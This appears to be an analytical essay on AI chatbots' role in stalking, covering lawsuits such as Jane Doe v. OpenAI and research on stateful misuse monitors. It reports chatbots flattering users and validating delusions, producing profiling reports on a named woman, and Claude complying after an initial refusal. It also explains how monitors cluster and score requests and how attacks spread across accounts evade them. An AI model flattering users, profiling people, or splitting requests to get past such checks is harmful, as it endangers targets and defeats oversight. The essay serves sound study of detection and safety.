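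Someone who read the whole file would have seen a customer who already knew where a woman lived and was determined to learn where else to find her. That would have been a good reason to ask him some questions, though not proof that he was a stalker, because a process server might want the same thing. One of Docusearch's owners phoned Youens on the day of the first order, and the company's records show another call a week later that lasted less than a minute, but the company never learned why he wanted the information. Throughout this time, he had a website about stalking and killing Boyer.

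### Foreseeability and notice

Boyer's mother sued Docusearch, and a federal court asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court whether a broker owes any duty to the person it looks up. People normally have no duty to protect others from a third party's crimes, because they may assume others will obey the law. An exception applies when their conduct creates a special temptation and opportunity for crime. The court held that selling personal information can do this, so a broker must take reasonable care before disclosing someone's details to a client.

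The duty depends on whether a reasonable supplier should have foreseen this kind of harm. The court relied on general facts, such as that stalkers sometimes hire investigators and that about 1.4 million Americans were stalked each year, and did not need evidence that Docusearch suspected Youens. It also said that the duty applies especially when the broker knows neither the client nor the client's purpose, so a supplier cannot escape the duty by not asking questions.

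Notice is information a supplier receives from outside about a particular user, such as a complaint by the target. A supplier has to be careful with every customer because harm is foreseeable, but notice gives it a reason to treat one customer differently. Docusearch had no notice about Youens.

The court also held that Boyer's workplace was not private, since anyone could watch her go there. But the duty of care it recognized covers personal information in general, with no exception for facts that anyone could observe. If the same reasoning applied to an AI company, the company could not defend an answer about Keller's employer just by pointing out that the information was public.

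The court answered only questions of law. It did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless or whether the sale had caused Boyer's murder, although Sweet writes that it held the company liable for her death. Sweet himself doubts that the sale caused the murder, because Youens knew where Boyer lived and could have followed her to work. He also thinks murder is harder to foresee than stalking.

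Sweet compares brokers with gun shops, which American courts generally do not hold responsible for a customer's crimes if the sale was legal. But courts have disagreed about whether a seller is liable when the customer is visibly drunk. Michigan's Supreme Court refused to hold K-Mart responsible for a crime by a drunk customer who had legally bought ammunition there, reasoning that liability would make such products more expensive or unavailable for law-abiding people. A Florida court held that K-Mart could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk man who shot his girlfriend soon afterwards.

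Sweet accepts the New Hampshire ruling mainly because he thinks online brokers are very risky and not very useful. A general AI system is useful for far more things, so his argument would not make a provider responsible whenever a user turned out to be a stalker. The argument applies better to particular answers, because finding out where a private person works is much the same service whether a broker or a chatbot does it.

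### Jane Doe and the psychological reports

In one AI case, the target says she notified the provider herself. A San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe in April 2026 over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. He is a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had become convinced that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. The *Complaint* (2026), written by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this belief and told him that powerful people were watching him.

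After Doe ended the relationship, he allegedly asked ChatGPT to analyse the break-up. He then produced dozens of reports about her that looked like the work of a psychologist. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent material like this to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

Doe made these allegations without having seen the chat logs. She relied on the reports, his own descriptions of his chats, and emails to OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. She alleges that OpenAI received the following warnings.

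| Date | What happened, according to Doe | What OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 August 2025 | He makes reports about her with ChatGPT | Her name and his accusations, in the chats |
| 28 August | OpenAI suspends him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejects his appeal | An automated flag that did not concern her |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores his account and apologises | Whatever a human reviewer read in the account |
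| About 31 August | He emails the safety team a link to one of the reports | Her full name, in a message outside the chats |
| 13 November | Doe reports him as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker" | Notice from the target |
| 31 December | He uses ChatGPT to encode a message about her, which he sends to her and her family | Words that her lawyers call a death threat |

OpenAI's decision to restore the account in August is hard to judge because Doe does not know what set off the weapons flag. Her lawyers say the account contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But their evidence for those titles is a screenshot the man sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after the review, so the conversations may not have existed when the reviewer looked. The second title may also be less sinister than it sounds, because the man believed that sleep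 apnea in pregnant women was suffocating their unborn babies and had ChatGPT produce papers about it. A reviewer could have mistaken the flagged material for eccentric medical research. That would not explain why nobody acted on the reports about Doe, if the reviewer saw them.

If what Doe says is right, the failure in November looks much clearer. She gave OpenAI the man's name and email address, described the reports, asked for a permanent ban and offered further documents. OpenAI could have checked whether the complaint was true by looking at his user account, and he had already sent its safety team one of the reports. Doe also supplied facts that the chats may not have shown, including that he was sending the reports to people she knew. OpenAI replied the next day that her complaint was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

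By late December he was leaving threatening voicemails. The message he encoded with ChatGPT said that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. Someone worried about a missing friend could write the same message. It becomes alarming once the reader knows about the reports and Doe's complaint, so a check that scored only the request could easily miss the threat.

The campaign was only partly built from harmless requests. Many people might ask a chatbot to help them make sense of a break-up, but dozens of scored reports about one named woman suggest a fixation. Even a single report may have broken OpenAI's rules, which Doe's lawyers say banned profiling people without permission and rating them on their personal traits. The number of reports would have been useful evidence in August, and by mid-November OpenAI also had a complaint from the woman they were about.

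### What Doe wanted from OpenAI

Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

Doe's lawyers quickly asked OpenAI to close his account, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn any other targets and the police, and hand over his chat logs. According to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), OpenAI agreed only to suspend his account and take some steps to stop him opening new ones. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company said it was reviewing her claims and had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

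On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court was due to consider a longer injunction. He also gave the company four days to provide the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's reply to Doe in November, unless it meant the man's release.

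The temporary order is weak evidence that OpenAI was negligent. California judges weigh both the applicant's chance of winning and the harm that granting or refusing the order would do in the meantime, and a strong case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other. Locking one man's account would do OpenAI very little harm, though it could harm the man more. Gadget Review's *A Judge Cut One Man Off From ChatGPT* objected that the judge had neither heard from him nor considered his right to free speech.

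Doe's main legal argument resembles the one in Boyer's case. Under California law, a person's duty of care includes not exposing others to an unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable conduct. Doe also claims negligent entrustment, which means that OpenAI supplied ChatGPT to someone it knew or should have known was likely to use it dangerously.

In a separate lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doe's complaint would make the first defence much harder to use against her. OpenAI could still argue that a ban in November would not have prevented the threats, because the man could leave voicemails without its help.

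### Brett Dadig and the cases Futurism counted

Brett Dadig, the Pennsylvania podcaster, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, and a judge sentenced him in October 2026 to nearly four years in prison. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that the case involved 11 victims. Two had protection orders, which police say he violated. He turned up at women's homes and businesses, followed them from work and posted their private information online. He also talked about breaking women's fingers and jaws, and threatened to burn down gyms.

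ChatGPT seems mainly to have encouraged Dadig. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, he used it to get validation for behaviour that included threats and doxxing. It is unclear what he typed and when, or whether OpenAI noticed, so the case can't show that OpenAI missed a pattern. The campaign also wasn't made up of harmless acts, since it involved threats and protection orders.

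Much of the evidence against Dadig was public, because he discussed the women on his podcast. Youens had also published his plans. A broker that is about to sell the location of a woman's workplace for $109 could reasonably search for its customer's name first. An AI company could not search for every user's name without monitoring users' lives far outside its service. But if one of the women had sent OpenAI a recording of the podcast, the company would have had notice and could have checked Dadig's account.

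Doe's experience is not unique. Dupré writes in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that by February 2026 Futurism had found at least ten cases in which a chatbot fed a user's fixation on another person. They ended in domestic abuse, harassment or stalking. The count does not show how common such cases are.

A fixation of this kind grows partly through the chatbot's replies. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* mentions a study in *Science* which found that language models endorse users 49% more often than humans do, even when the users' actions are harmful or illegal. A single approving answer reduced people's willingness to resolve a conflict by up to 28%. The study makes it more plausible that chatbots can strengthen a grievance, but it doesn't show that they cause stalking, since most people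 in a conflict are not stalkers.

Providers can deal with some of this without monitoring anyone across conversations, by training a model to question one-sided accusations or to refuse to diagnose a named person who is not there. Doe is asking for an injunction that would forbid ChatGPT to produce diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. A blanket ban could also deny victims help in recognising a partner's behaviour as abuse.

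### Darren Zhou's two months of messages

Darren Zhou, the Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, had worked as a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). In March 2026 he told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) quotes a message saying that if he could not have her, no one could. Bardo had written almost the same thing to his sister, but OpenAI could read what Zhou wrote.

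OpenAI alerted the authorities in May. According to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026), Zhou had by then spent about two months describing an escalating plan for a murder and suicide. His messages included details of the woman's schedule and location, and of weapons he claimed to have bought. His lawyer later said he owned no guns.

The woman had kept the anonymous harassing messages she received. Detectives compared them with the chats and found details unique to Zhou. OpenAI's records showed what he wanted to do, and the messages showed that someone was contacting her. The police could combine the two, which neither OpenAI nor the woman could have done alone.

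After Zhou pleaded guilty, the judge sentenced him to eight years of probation but withheld adjudication, meaning the court did not formally convict him. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for two of those years and attend a programme for domestic abusers. He may not contact the woman or possess weapons.

A monitor that looked at one message at a time could have caught Zhou's threats. He described the killing in March, but the report came in May, a delay that needs explaining. OpenAI's system may have missed the early messages, or its reviewers may not have thought the danger was imminent. Either way, quicker action on explicit threats would probably have protected this woman better than trying to infer a campaign from his innocent remarks.

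The same is broadly true of Doe and of Dadig's victims. As far as is known, no provider uncovered any of the three AI cases by linking a series of ordinary requests. Boyer's murder is the closest to a campaign built from such requests, and it happened more than twenty years before ChatGPT. But we can't conclude from the known cases that quiet campaigns are rare, because harassers who reveal little are the least likely to be discovered.

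### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI's test for referring a user to police is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. According to 박, the company says only that it may report the user, even when its reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

Zhou's messages plainly met that standard. Doe's complaint in November probably did not, because she reported humiliation, severe distress and anxiety attacks rather than a threat of violence. The explicit threats she describes began at the end of December. But OpenAI told her in its reply that it prohibits using its services for stalking and harassment, so it could have suspended the man in November even if it had no grounds to call the police.

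OpenAI may have changed its approach since then. Edelson PC cites a February 2026 BBC report that OpenAI had promised to revise its safety policies after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Doe's case is therefore better evidence of how the company handled complaints in 2025 than of how it handles them now.

The target may not find out about a suspension or a referral. Doe wanted OpenAI to warn everyone the man's chats identified as a target. A warning could give someone time to change the locks or apply for a court order. It would also reveal a user's private conversations to the person he was writing about, and if OpenAI had misread them, it would frighten that person for no reason. The danger in Zhou's messages would easily have justified that risk, but with the Keller log, a harasser could learn from the warning that his victim is preparing to take him to court.

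## Monitoring that remembers: how it works and what has been measured

Researchers judge single-context monitors, the kind that could have caught Darren Zhou's threats, by their recall and their false positive rate. Recall is the share of real misuse that a monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. The two usually rise together, because a monitor that flags cases more readily will flag more misuse and more innocent cases.

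### What one conversation can reveal

Monitors have become very accurate within a single conversation, at least at detecting hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a probe, a small program that uses the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. In new conversations, it caught 93.1% of the harmful segments, where a segment is one request, action or explanation. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model doing the same job, caught 72.7%. The probe caught only 78.7% of harmful requests that stood alone.

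The probe's false positive rate depended heavily on which conversations it checked. It flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in the main test, which included difficult cases, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same threshold.

The 93.1% figure also excludes the most doubtful segments. A language model labelled the segments by answering a series of questions about the rules. If its answers pointed to different conclusions, the segment got no label and was left out of the test. A similar exercise on the Keller log would probably label most of the requests harmless and leave out the rest.

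Alfano and colleagues call their probe stateful because it uses what came earlier in a conversation, but it carries nothing over to the next one. If the Keller user spread twelve requests over nine conversations, the probe would process each conversation without information from the others.

Providers can still fail at much easier cases. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* describes a test Futurism ran in late 2025. Its reporters asked Grok how they would probably stalk a former partner if they were stalkers. Grok answered in detail, while ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined and encouraged the user to seek mental health care.

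The problem with that question was recognisable without any knowledge of earlier conversations. The test covered only the chatbots' answers, so it does not show whether xAI flagged the account afterwards, and Grok may have changed since. But if a provider's system answers an openly stated stalking question, fixing that is more urgent than linking harmless questions together.

### A stateful monitor, step by step

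A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier conversations or accounts and uses it to judge a new request. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built one to catch hackers who spread an attack over many accounts. A monitor without memory caught nearly all attacks that took place inside one conversation, but at modest false positive rates it caught only about 20% of attacks that were spread out.

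For every new request, the stateful monitor goes through these steps:

1. A single-context monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and the conversation so far into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any number of users. It assigns the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
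4. It stores suspicious requests in the cluster's memory with their scores, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by suspicion.
5. It adds up the highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. It also requires a minimum number of earlier requests to have passed a lower threshold individually.
6. If both conditions hold, a language model examines the new request together with the most suspicious stored ones, and allows or refuses it.

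If a single request scores high, but not high enough for an outright refusal, the system calls the language model without waiting for the sum.

Let *e* be the vector of the new request and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on the centres of the clusters. The system picks the cluster *j* with the largest product *e* · *c*ⱼ. It calls the language model when the sum of the *k* highest scores in that cluster, *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ, is greater than a threshold *T*.

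Suppose *k* is 4 and *T* is 1.6. Four requests from four accounts each score 0.45, which is too low for a refusal. Together they score 1.8, so the language model examines them as a group. If each had scored 0.1, the total would have been 0.4 and the model would not have examined them. The method can combine weak signals, but each fragment has to look at least slightly suspicious.

The clusters make the monitor fast enough for live use. Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a large service, but there are far fewer clusters than conversations. Most requests never reach the language model, and the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of them.

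### How much memory helped

Brown and colleagues hid 50 hacking tasks in a stream of harmless conversations, mostly about coding and web use. They repeated the test with different samples of harmless traffic and two ratios of harmless to harmful conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
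| 10 | Single-context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-context, at its best | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single-context, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

At the larger ratio, memory raised recall by about 11 percentage points without adding false alarms. A provider that wanted to catch 85% of attacks could instead do so with fewer than half as many false alarms. The stateful monitor also stopped attacks about 30% earlier, which matters for harassment too, because users can keep any answers they receive before they are stopped.

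Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false positive rates differ between the two ratios. But a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so its gain could be smaller than in the test. The test also used a lenient standard, counting an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, even when others had gone through.

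Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that determined evasion weakens monitors of this kind. The exercise also showed that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long, causing many false alarms about innocent users. The team changed how the system stores and ranks evidence to reduce these false alarms.

Memory also helped the monitor catch ordinary attempts to trick the model, because attackers reused variants of the same trick across accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across conversations. More activity within one conversation also helped at first, but the effect soon levelled off.

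### What should a monitor keep?

Brown's monitor groups requests by topic, regardless of who made them. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead groups evidence by account. Experts list the components that a particular kind of attack requires. A language model checks the answers in each conversation and marks which components the user has obtained. The system combines these marks into one list for the account and never removes any. It flags the account when the list contains a large enough share of the required components.

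Harmless conversations add nothing to the list, so they cannot dilute the evidence in it, whereas averaging could hide a few worrying answers among hundreds of ordinary ones. The provider can also explain a flag by naming the components the user has collected.

Isak and Dressman tested the system on 336 scenarios. A monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the harmful cases, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Their account-level system caught 75.0%, only slightly more than the 72.0% caught by an alternative that kept the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations. The researchers deliberately balanced the numbers of harmful and harmless cases. On a real service, where attacks are much rarer, a larger share of alarms would be false.

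Another benchmark suggests that a monitor can do worse with the full history than with a selection from it. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, compared a judge that looked at one session at a time with a language model that received the full log of every session. When the evidence was visible only across sessions, both lost about half of their recall on an easier set. A language model that received at most 50 selected fragments lost much less. The full logs were short enough for the model to process, so missing text does not explain its loss. It apparently had trouble finding the important parts.

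That result is tentative because each set had only 54 scenarios and all the tests used models from one company. But it suggests that a provider could store a user's whole history and still miss the pattern in it.

A selective memory has the opposite weakness, because someone has to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. Isak and Dressman make this objection to systems that keep only the most suspicious items. In the Keller log, the employer's name looks unremarkable on day 3 but becomes important on day 38, when the user asks for the working hours. A memory that ranked requests by suspicion would probably have discarded the name by then. For detecting dossiers, a list of what the user has obtained seems better.

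### Grouping by target

All of these results concern hacking, other attacks on computer systems, or weapons. There appears to be no published test of a stateful monitor on harassment or stalking. Related research covers different questions. For example, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) evaluates how well models answer questions about abuse through phones and other technology, not whether they can detect an abuser.

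The case in Azarafrooz's benchmark closest to the Keller log is a series of legitimate questions that together reveal a company's staff structure and internal systems. In both, no single question reveals the purpose. But the benchmark questions are all about one organisation, and the system being tested has written rules about what it may disclose, while a general chatbot has no such rules about Robin Keller.

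Detecting harassment would require grouping requests differently. The subtasks of a hacking attack often resemble each other because they come from the same technical goal, but the Keller requests have a person in common. A system that groups by topic would probably put the request about photographs with other people's requests about photographs, and the formal letter with other formal letters.

| How the provider groups evidence | What happens to the Keller requests | What else is in the group |
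|---|---|---|
| By topic, across all users | They scatter over many clusters | Similar errands by strangers |
| By account | They stay together | The user's requests about everybody else |
| By account and target | They stay together | Nothing, if the provider identifies Keller correctly |
| By target, across all accounts | They stay together | Requests from Keller's friends, employer and others |

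Grouping requests by account is not precise enough, because a process server's requests about several people could fill the same list as the user's requests about Keller. The provider would need a separate list for each pair of user and target.

That requires the system to work out whom each request is about. The Keller log makes this easy by using a surname, but real users write "my ex" or "she", or upload a photograph without a name. If the system confuses two people who share a name, two brief searches can look like one long fixation. If it fails to connect "my ex" with Keller, it will treat related requests as separate. These mistakes would add to any mistakes in judging the series.

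Grouping requests by target across all accounts could reveal several people working together against one person, but it would also include everyone with an ordinary reason to ask about that person. Starting with one user's requests about one target avoids this, though it would miss a group in which each member asked for little.

### Suspicion is the wrong thing to add up

Even with the right grouping, Brown's scoring method would probably miss the Keller log, because most of the log's requests deserve a suspicion score close to zero. Adding up the highest scores does not help if none is high, and the rule that several requests must each pass a lower threshold would exclude the log.

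Isak and Dressman's approach suits a dossier better because it measures what the user has obtained instead of how suspicious each request sounds. They argue that people can easily disguise their intentions, whereas the answers and an agent's actions show what help they received. In Keller's case, the list might record that the user has now obtained a workplace, a likely schedule and a description of a car, which would be a good reason to look more closely.

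But this only finds the dossier, and the woman preparing for court needs nearly the same one as the harasser. Isak and Dressman could more safely leave intent aside because their phishing example ends with a working page for stealing passwords, which few innocent people need. They allow a provider to add a separate measure of intent. In the Keller case, the provider would have to rely mostly on that measure to tell the two users apart.

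Brown and colleagues could also decide for themselves what counted as misuse in their test. They treated exercises from hacking competitions as forbidden, although many people do such exercises legitimately. According to the instructions given to the language model, this could block useful defensive work. But a provider that treated every file on a private person as misuse would turn away people who need one for a restraining order.

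Memory could help most in the last step, when a language model examines the evidence. A provider that stores messages for 30 days would still have the ones the user uploaded on day 15, so on day 38 the model could retrieve them and check who had told whom to stay away.

For this to work, a harassment monitor must store the draft court statement and any messages in the user's favour, as well as incriminating material. Brown's system selects the most suspicious items from a cluster, which makes sense when its main purpose is to detect an attack. If a harassment monitor did the same, the model that makes the decision would receive a one-sided file, and more memory could make it more confident in a wrong answer.

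A fair test would need logs in which the same requests come with different explanations, such as a former partner's and an applicant's. Its harmless conversations should include some with process servers, journalists, genealogists and people looking for lost relatives. The choice of harmless conversations matters because the probe in Alfano's test flagged difficult ones almost ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. A harassment monitor could make few errors on conversations about recipes and homework and still flag a large share of the victims who ask for help.

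### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published the closest thing to a provider's own test of how memory affects a model's responses in cases of violence between people. It measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response when it had "safety summaries", short notes on warning signs in earlier conversations. In test conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, OpenAI reports an improvement with GPT-5.5 Instant of 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

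The results suggest that a small amount of memory can improve a model's answers, but OpenAI gave only relative gains. Without the starting rates, we can't tell how often the model still responded badly. OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers with and without the summaries, but this doesn't measure the false positive rate.

The notes can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note about who threatened whom could mislead the model in every later conversation that uses it.

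OpenAI also considers past and repeat violations when it decides on a penalty, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. That helps against someone who keeps breaking the rules, but the Keller user may not have broken one yet, so there would be no violations to count.

Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026) reports that Jane Doe alleges, among other things, that the company ignored safety flags.

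### Why Clio would probably miss Keller

Anthropic's Clio system finds patterns across many conversations with Claude by grouping similar ones and summarizing what people are doing. *Clio* (2024) explains that AI models remove personal details and that a topic must meet strict minimum sizes before it appears in the results.

Anthropic describes using Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern across them revealed the network. This is evidence that a provider can detect a harmful series of individually permitted requests.

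Unlike the Keller log, though, the spam network was large and repetitive. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections, reports that Clio removes groups with too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations. The Keller user had nine. Clio is also instructed to remove personal information, which would include the name that connects those nine conversations. These measures protect Keller's privacy in Clio's reports, but they would also hide a campaign against Keller.

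Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that its general analysis with Clio covers broad patterns and never a specific person's behaviour. Its safety staff can also use Clio for enforcement, which can require a review of individual accounts, so Anthropic limits who may use it this way. These staff could therefore examine the Keller account if something else drew their attention to it, but Clio's public description gives little reason to expect that Clio would alert them to it.

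### Dossiers in the threat reports

Both companies also investigate serious misuse by hand. Anthropic has combined Clio with classifiers and summaries of large numbers of conversations to find and ban accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement team, from intelligence partners and from public sources.

Some of the resulting cases involve files on named people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based operation that used Claude to compile dossiers on religious figures across Asia, including private citizens. The operators collected birth dates, social media accounts and points of leverage. Anthropic, whose rules forbid surveillance and profiling without consent, banned the operators' Claude accounts.

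It also admits that its safeguards performed unevenly. In one of several related cases linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude refused a request, then complied after further prompting. In another, it complied across many sessions without intervention. Some of these users openly told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the Chinese state. A private harasser who asks for an employer's name gives a monitor much less evidence of misuse.

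Anthropic's report covers seven areas of misuse but not personal harassment, so it contains no evidence about how well the company would detect private stalkers. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases for the report, so it may have detected stalkers and left them out.

The most relevant case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who mostly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Editing a report is an ordinary task, but the text of these reports revealed a campaign to harass Chinese dissidents, including false claims that one of them had died.

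OpenAI's investigators compared the reports with what they could find online. They found a website that published private information about dissidents, as well as social media posts that matched the user's descriptions. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a smear campaign against a Japanese politician. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

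The investigators could check that user's claims because the campaign was public. If a former partner sends Keller letters and waits outside the office, there may be nothing online to find, and the investigators would probably learn of it only if Keller or someone close to Keller complained.

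## False suspicion, privacy and how much evidence each response needs

A complaint directs a provider to one account, but a monitor that looks for harassers without a complaint has to examine every account. Nearly all of those accounts belong to people who aren't harassing anyone, so even a low false positive rate produces a very large number of false alarms.

### Illustration 1: ten million accounts

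No provider appears to have published how many of its users harass someone with its AI's help, so the account figures here are invented. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to harassers, and its monitor performs as well as the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues tested on hacking. That monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47% when harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1.

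| | Harassers' accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 658 | about 147,000 |
| Not flagged | 342 | about 9,852,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 224 would be right. A flagged account is about 45 times as likely to belong to a harasser as one picked at random, but only 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a harasser, so the chance is still less than half of one percent.

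Even if harassers were ten times as common, only about 1 flag in 23 would be right. With the original 1,000 harassers, half the flags would be right only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent account in 15,000. Brown's monitor wrongly flagged about one conversation in 68.

Staff could still read everything the monitor flagged. At ten minutes per account, that would take about 24,600 hours, or roughly 14 people working full time for a year, which a large company can afford. The stronger objection is that they would spend nearly all that time reading the private conversations of users who had done nothing wrong.

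The calculation also mixes two units, because Brown and colleagues counted recall by attack but false positives by conversation. An innocent user with nine conversations has nine chances to set off a false alarm. If those chances were independent, the monitor would flag about 12.5% of such users, or 1.25 million people if everyone had nine conversations. The real figure would be lower, because someone whose work sets off one alarm will probably set off more. A monitor designed for harassment could have quite different error rates from one designed for hacking, but it would still be looking for a very small group among millions of people.

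### Illustration 2: twelve weak signals

Someone who wants to judge the whole series might answer that a single flag is the wrong measure. Each of the twelve lines in the Keller log is only slightly suspicious, but weak evidence can add up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30%, for example, is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose each of the twelve requests is 1.5 times as likely to come from a harasser as from an innocent user. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5:

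odds afterwards = odds before × 1.5¹² ≈ odds before × 130

If the provider knows nothing else about the user, it starts from odds of 1 in 10,000. The twelve requests multiply those odds by 130, which gives a probability of about 1.3%. If Keller has made a credible complaint, the provider might start from a probability of 30%, and the same requests raise it to about 98%.

The first result seems about right, but the 98% that would seem to justify closing the account is badly wrong, because the requests are not independent. Two pieces of evidence are independent in the required sense if, once we know whether the user is a harasser, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. An innocent user who asks for Keller's county, employer and car is very likely to be filling in court forms, and will therefore probably want Keller's working hours too. By multiplying, the provider treats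 each further request as a separate coincidence, although the same court forms would explain all of them.

A better calculation separates the innocent users into those who have a reason to compile the file and those who don't. Suppose that after Keller's complaint there is a 30% chance that the user is a harasser, a 50% chance that the user is gathering evidence against Keller, and a 20% chance that Keller has simply accused the wrong person. Harassers and people gathering evidence produce the whole series equally often, and other users produce it 130 times less often. The probability that the user is a harasser is then

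30 ÷ (30 + 50 + 20/130) ≈ 37%

So the twelve requests raise the probability from 30% to 37% by almost ruling out the third possibility, that Keller has accused the wrong person. They don't help decide between the other two, and more requests wouldn't either.

A single message could raise the probability much more. Suppose the exchange the user uploaded on day 15 contains a plain request from Keller to be left alone, and such a message is 20 times as likely to appear in a harasser's account as in an innocent one. The probability would then rise from 37% to about 92%.

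The 50% in this calculation is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 5% of complaints like Keller's were about someone gathering evidence, and 65% were about the wrong person, the series would raise the probability from 30% to about 85%. A provider that wanted to rely on a series would therefore need to know how often innocent people produce the same one, which nobody seems to have measured.

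### Journalists, process servers, biographers and relatives

Like people preparing for court, process servers might innocently produce such a log, since they need the most dangerous items in it. They differ from harassers because they look for many people and lose interest in each once they have delivered the papers. A monitor that kept a separate list for each target could miss this, so it would also have to record how many other people the user had looked up. A high count would not clear a user by itself, since Brett Dadig's case involved 11 victims.

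Biographers might make more requests about one person than anyone else, but they mostly ask about the past, such as where their subject went to school and whom she married. Many of their subjects are also famous or dead. A monitor that looked for requests about a private person's current whereabouts would not flag most biographers.

Journalists are harder to separate from harassers. A reporter investigating a landlord may look for his home, his companies and his friends after he has refused to speak to her, and she may well be right to persist. Asking why she wants the information would also put her at more risk than most people, because a full answer would reveal an unpublished story to a company. That could endanger a source, and the story might be about that company. Saying only that she is a journalist would not distinguish her from a harasser, who could make the same claim.

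Requests from worried relatives may be the hardest to judge. Suppose a mother whose adult son has stopped answering her calls asks about his employer, his friends and his car. He may be ill or in trouble, or he may have cut her off deliberately, as people who leave abusive families sometimes do. She may be sincerely worried in either case.

Without deciding whether the mother is abusive, the provider could explain how to report someone missing, or suggest a tracing service that passes on a message and lets the son choose whether to reply. That would give an innocent mother much of what she needs without giving an abusive one his address. It would be a poor substitute for the address in an emergency, but the police should be looking for him then anyway.

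### When the harasser complains first

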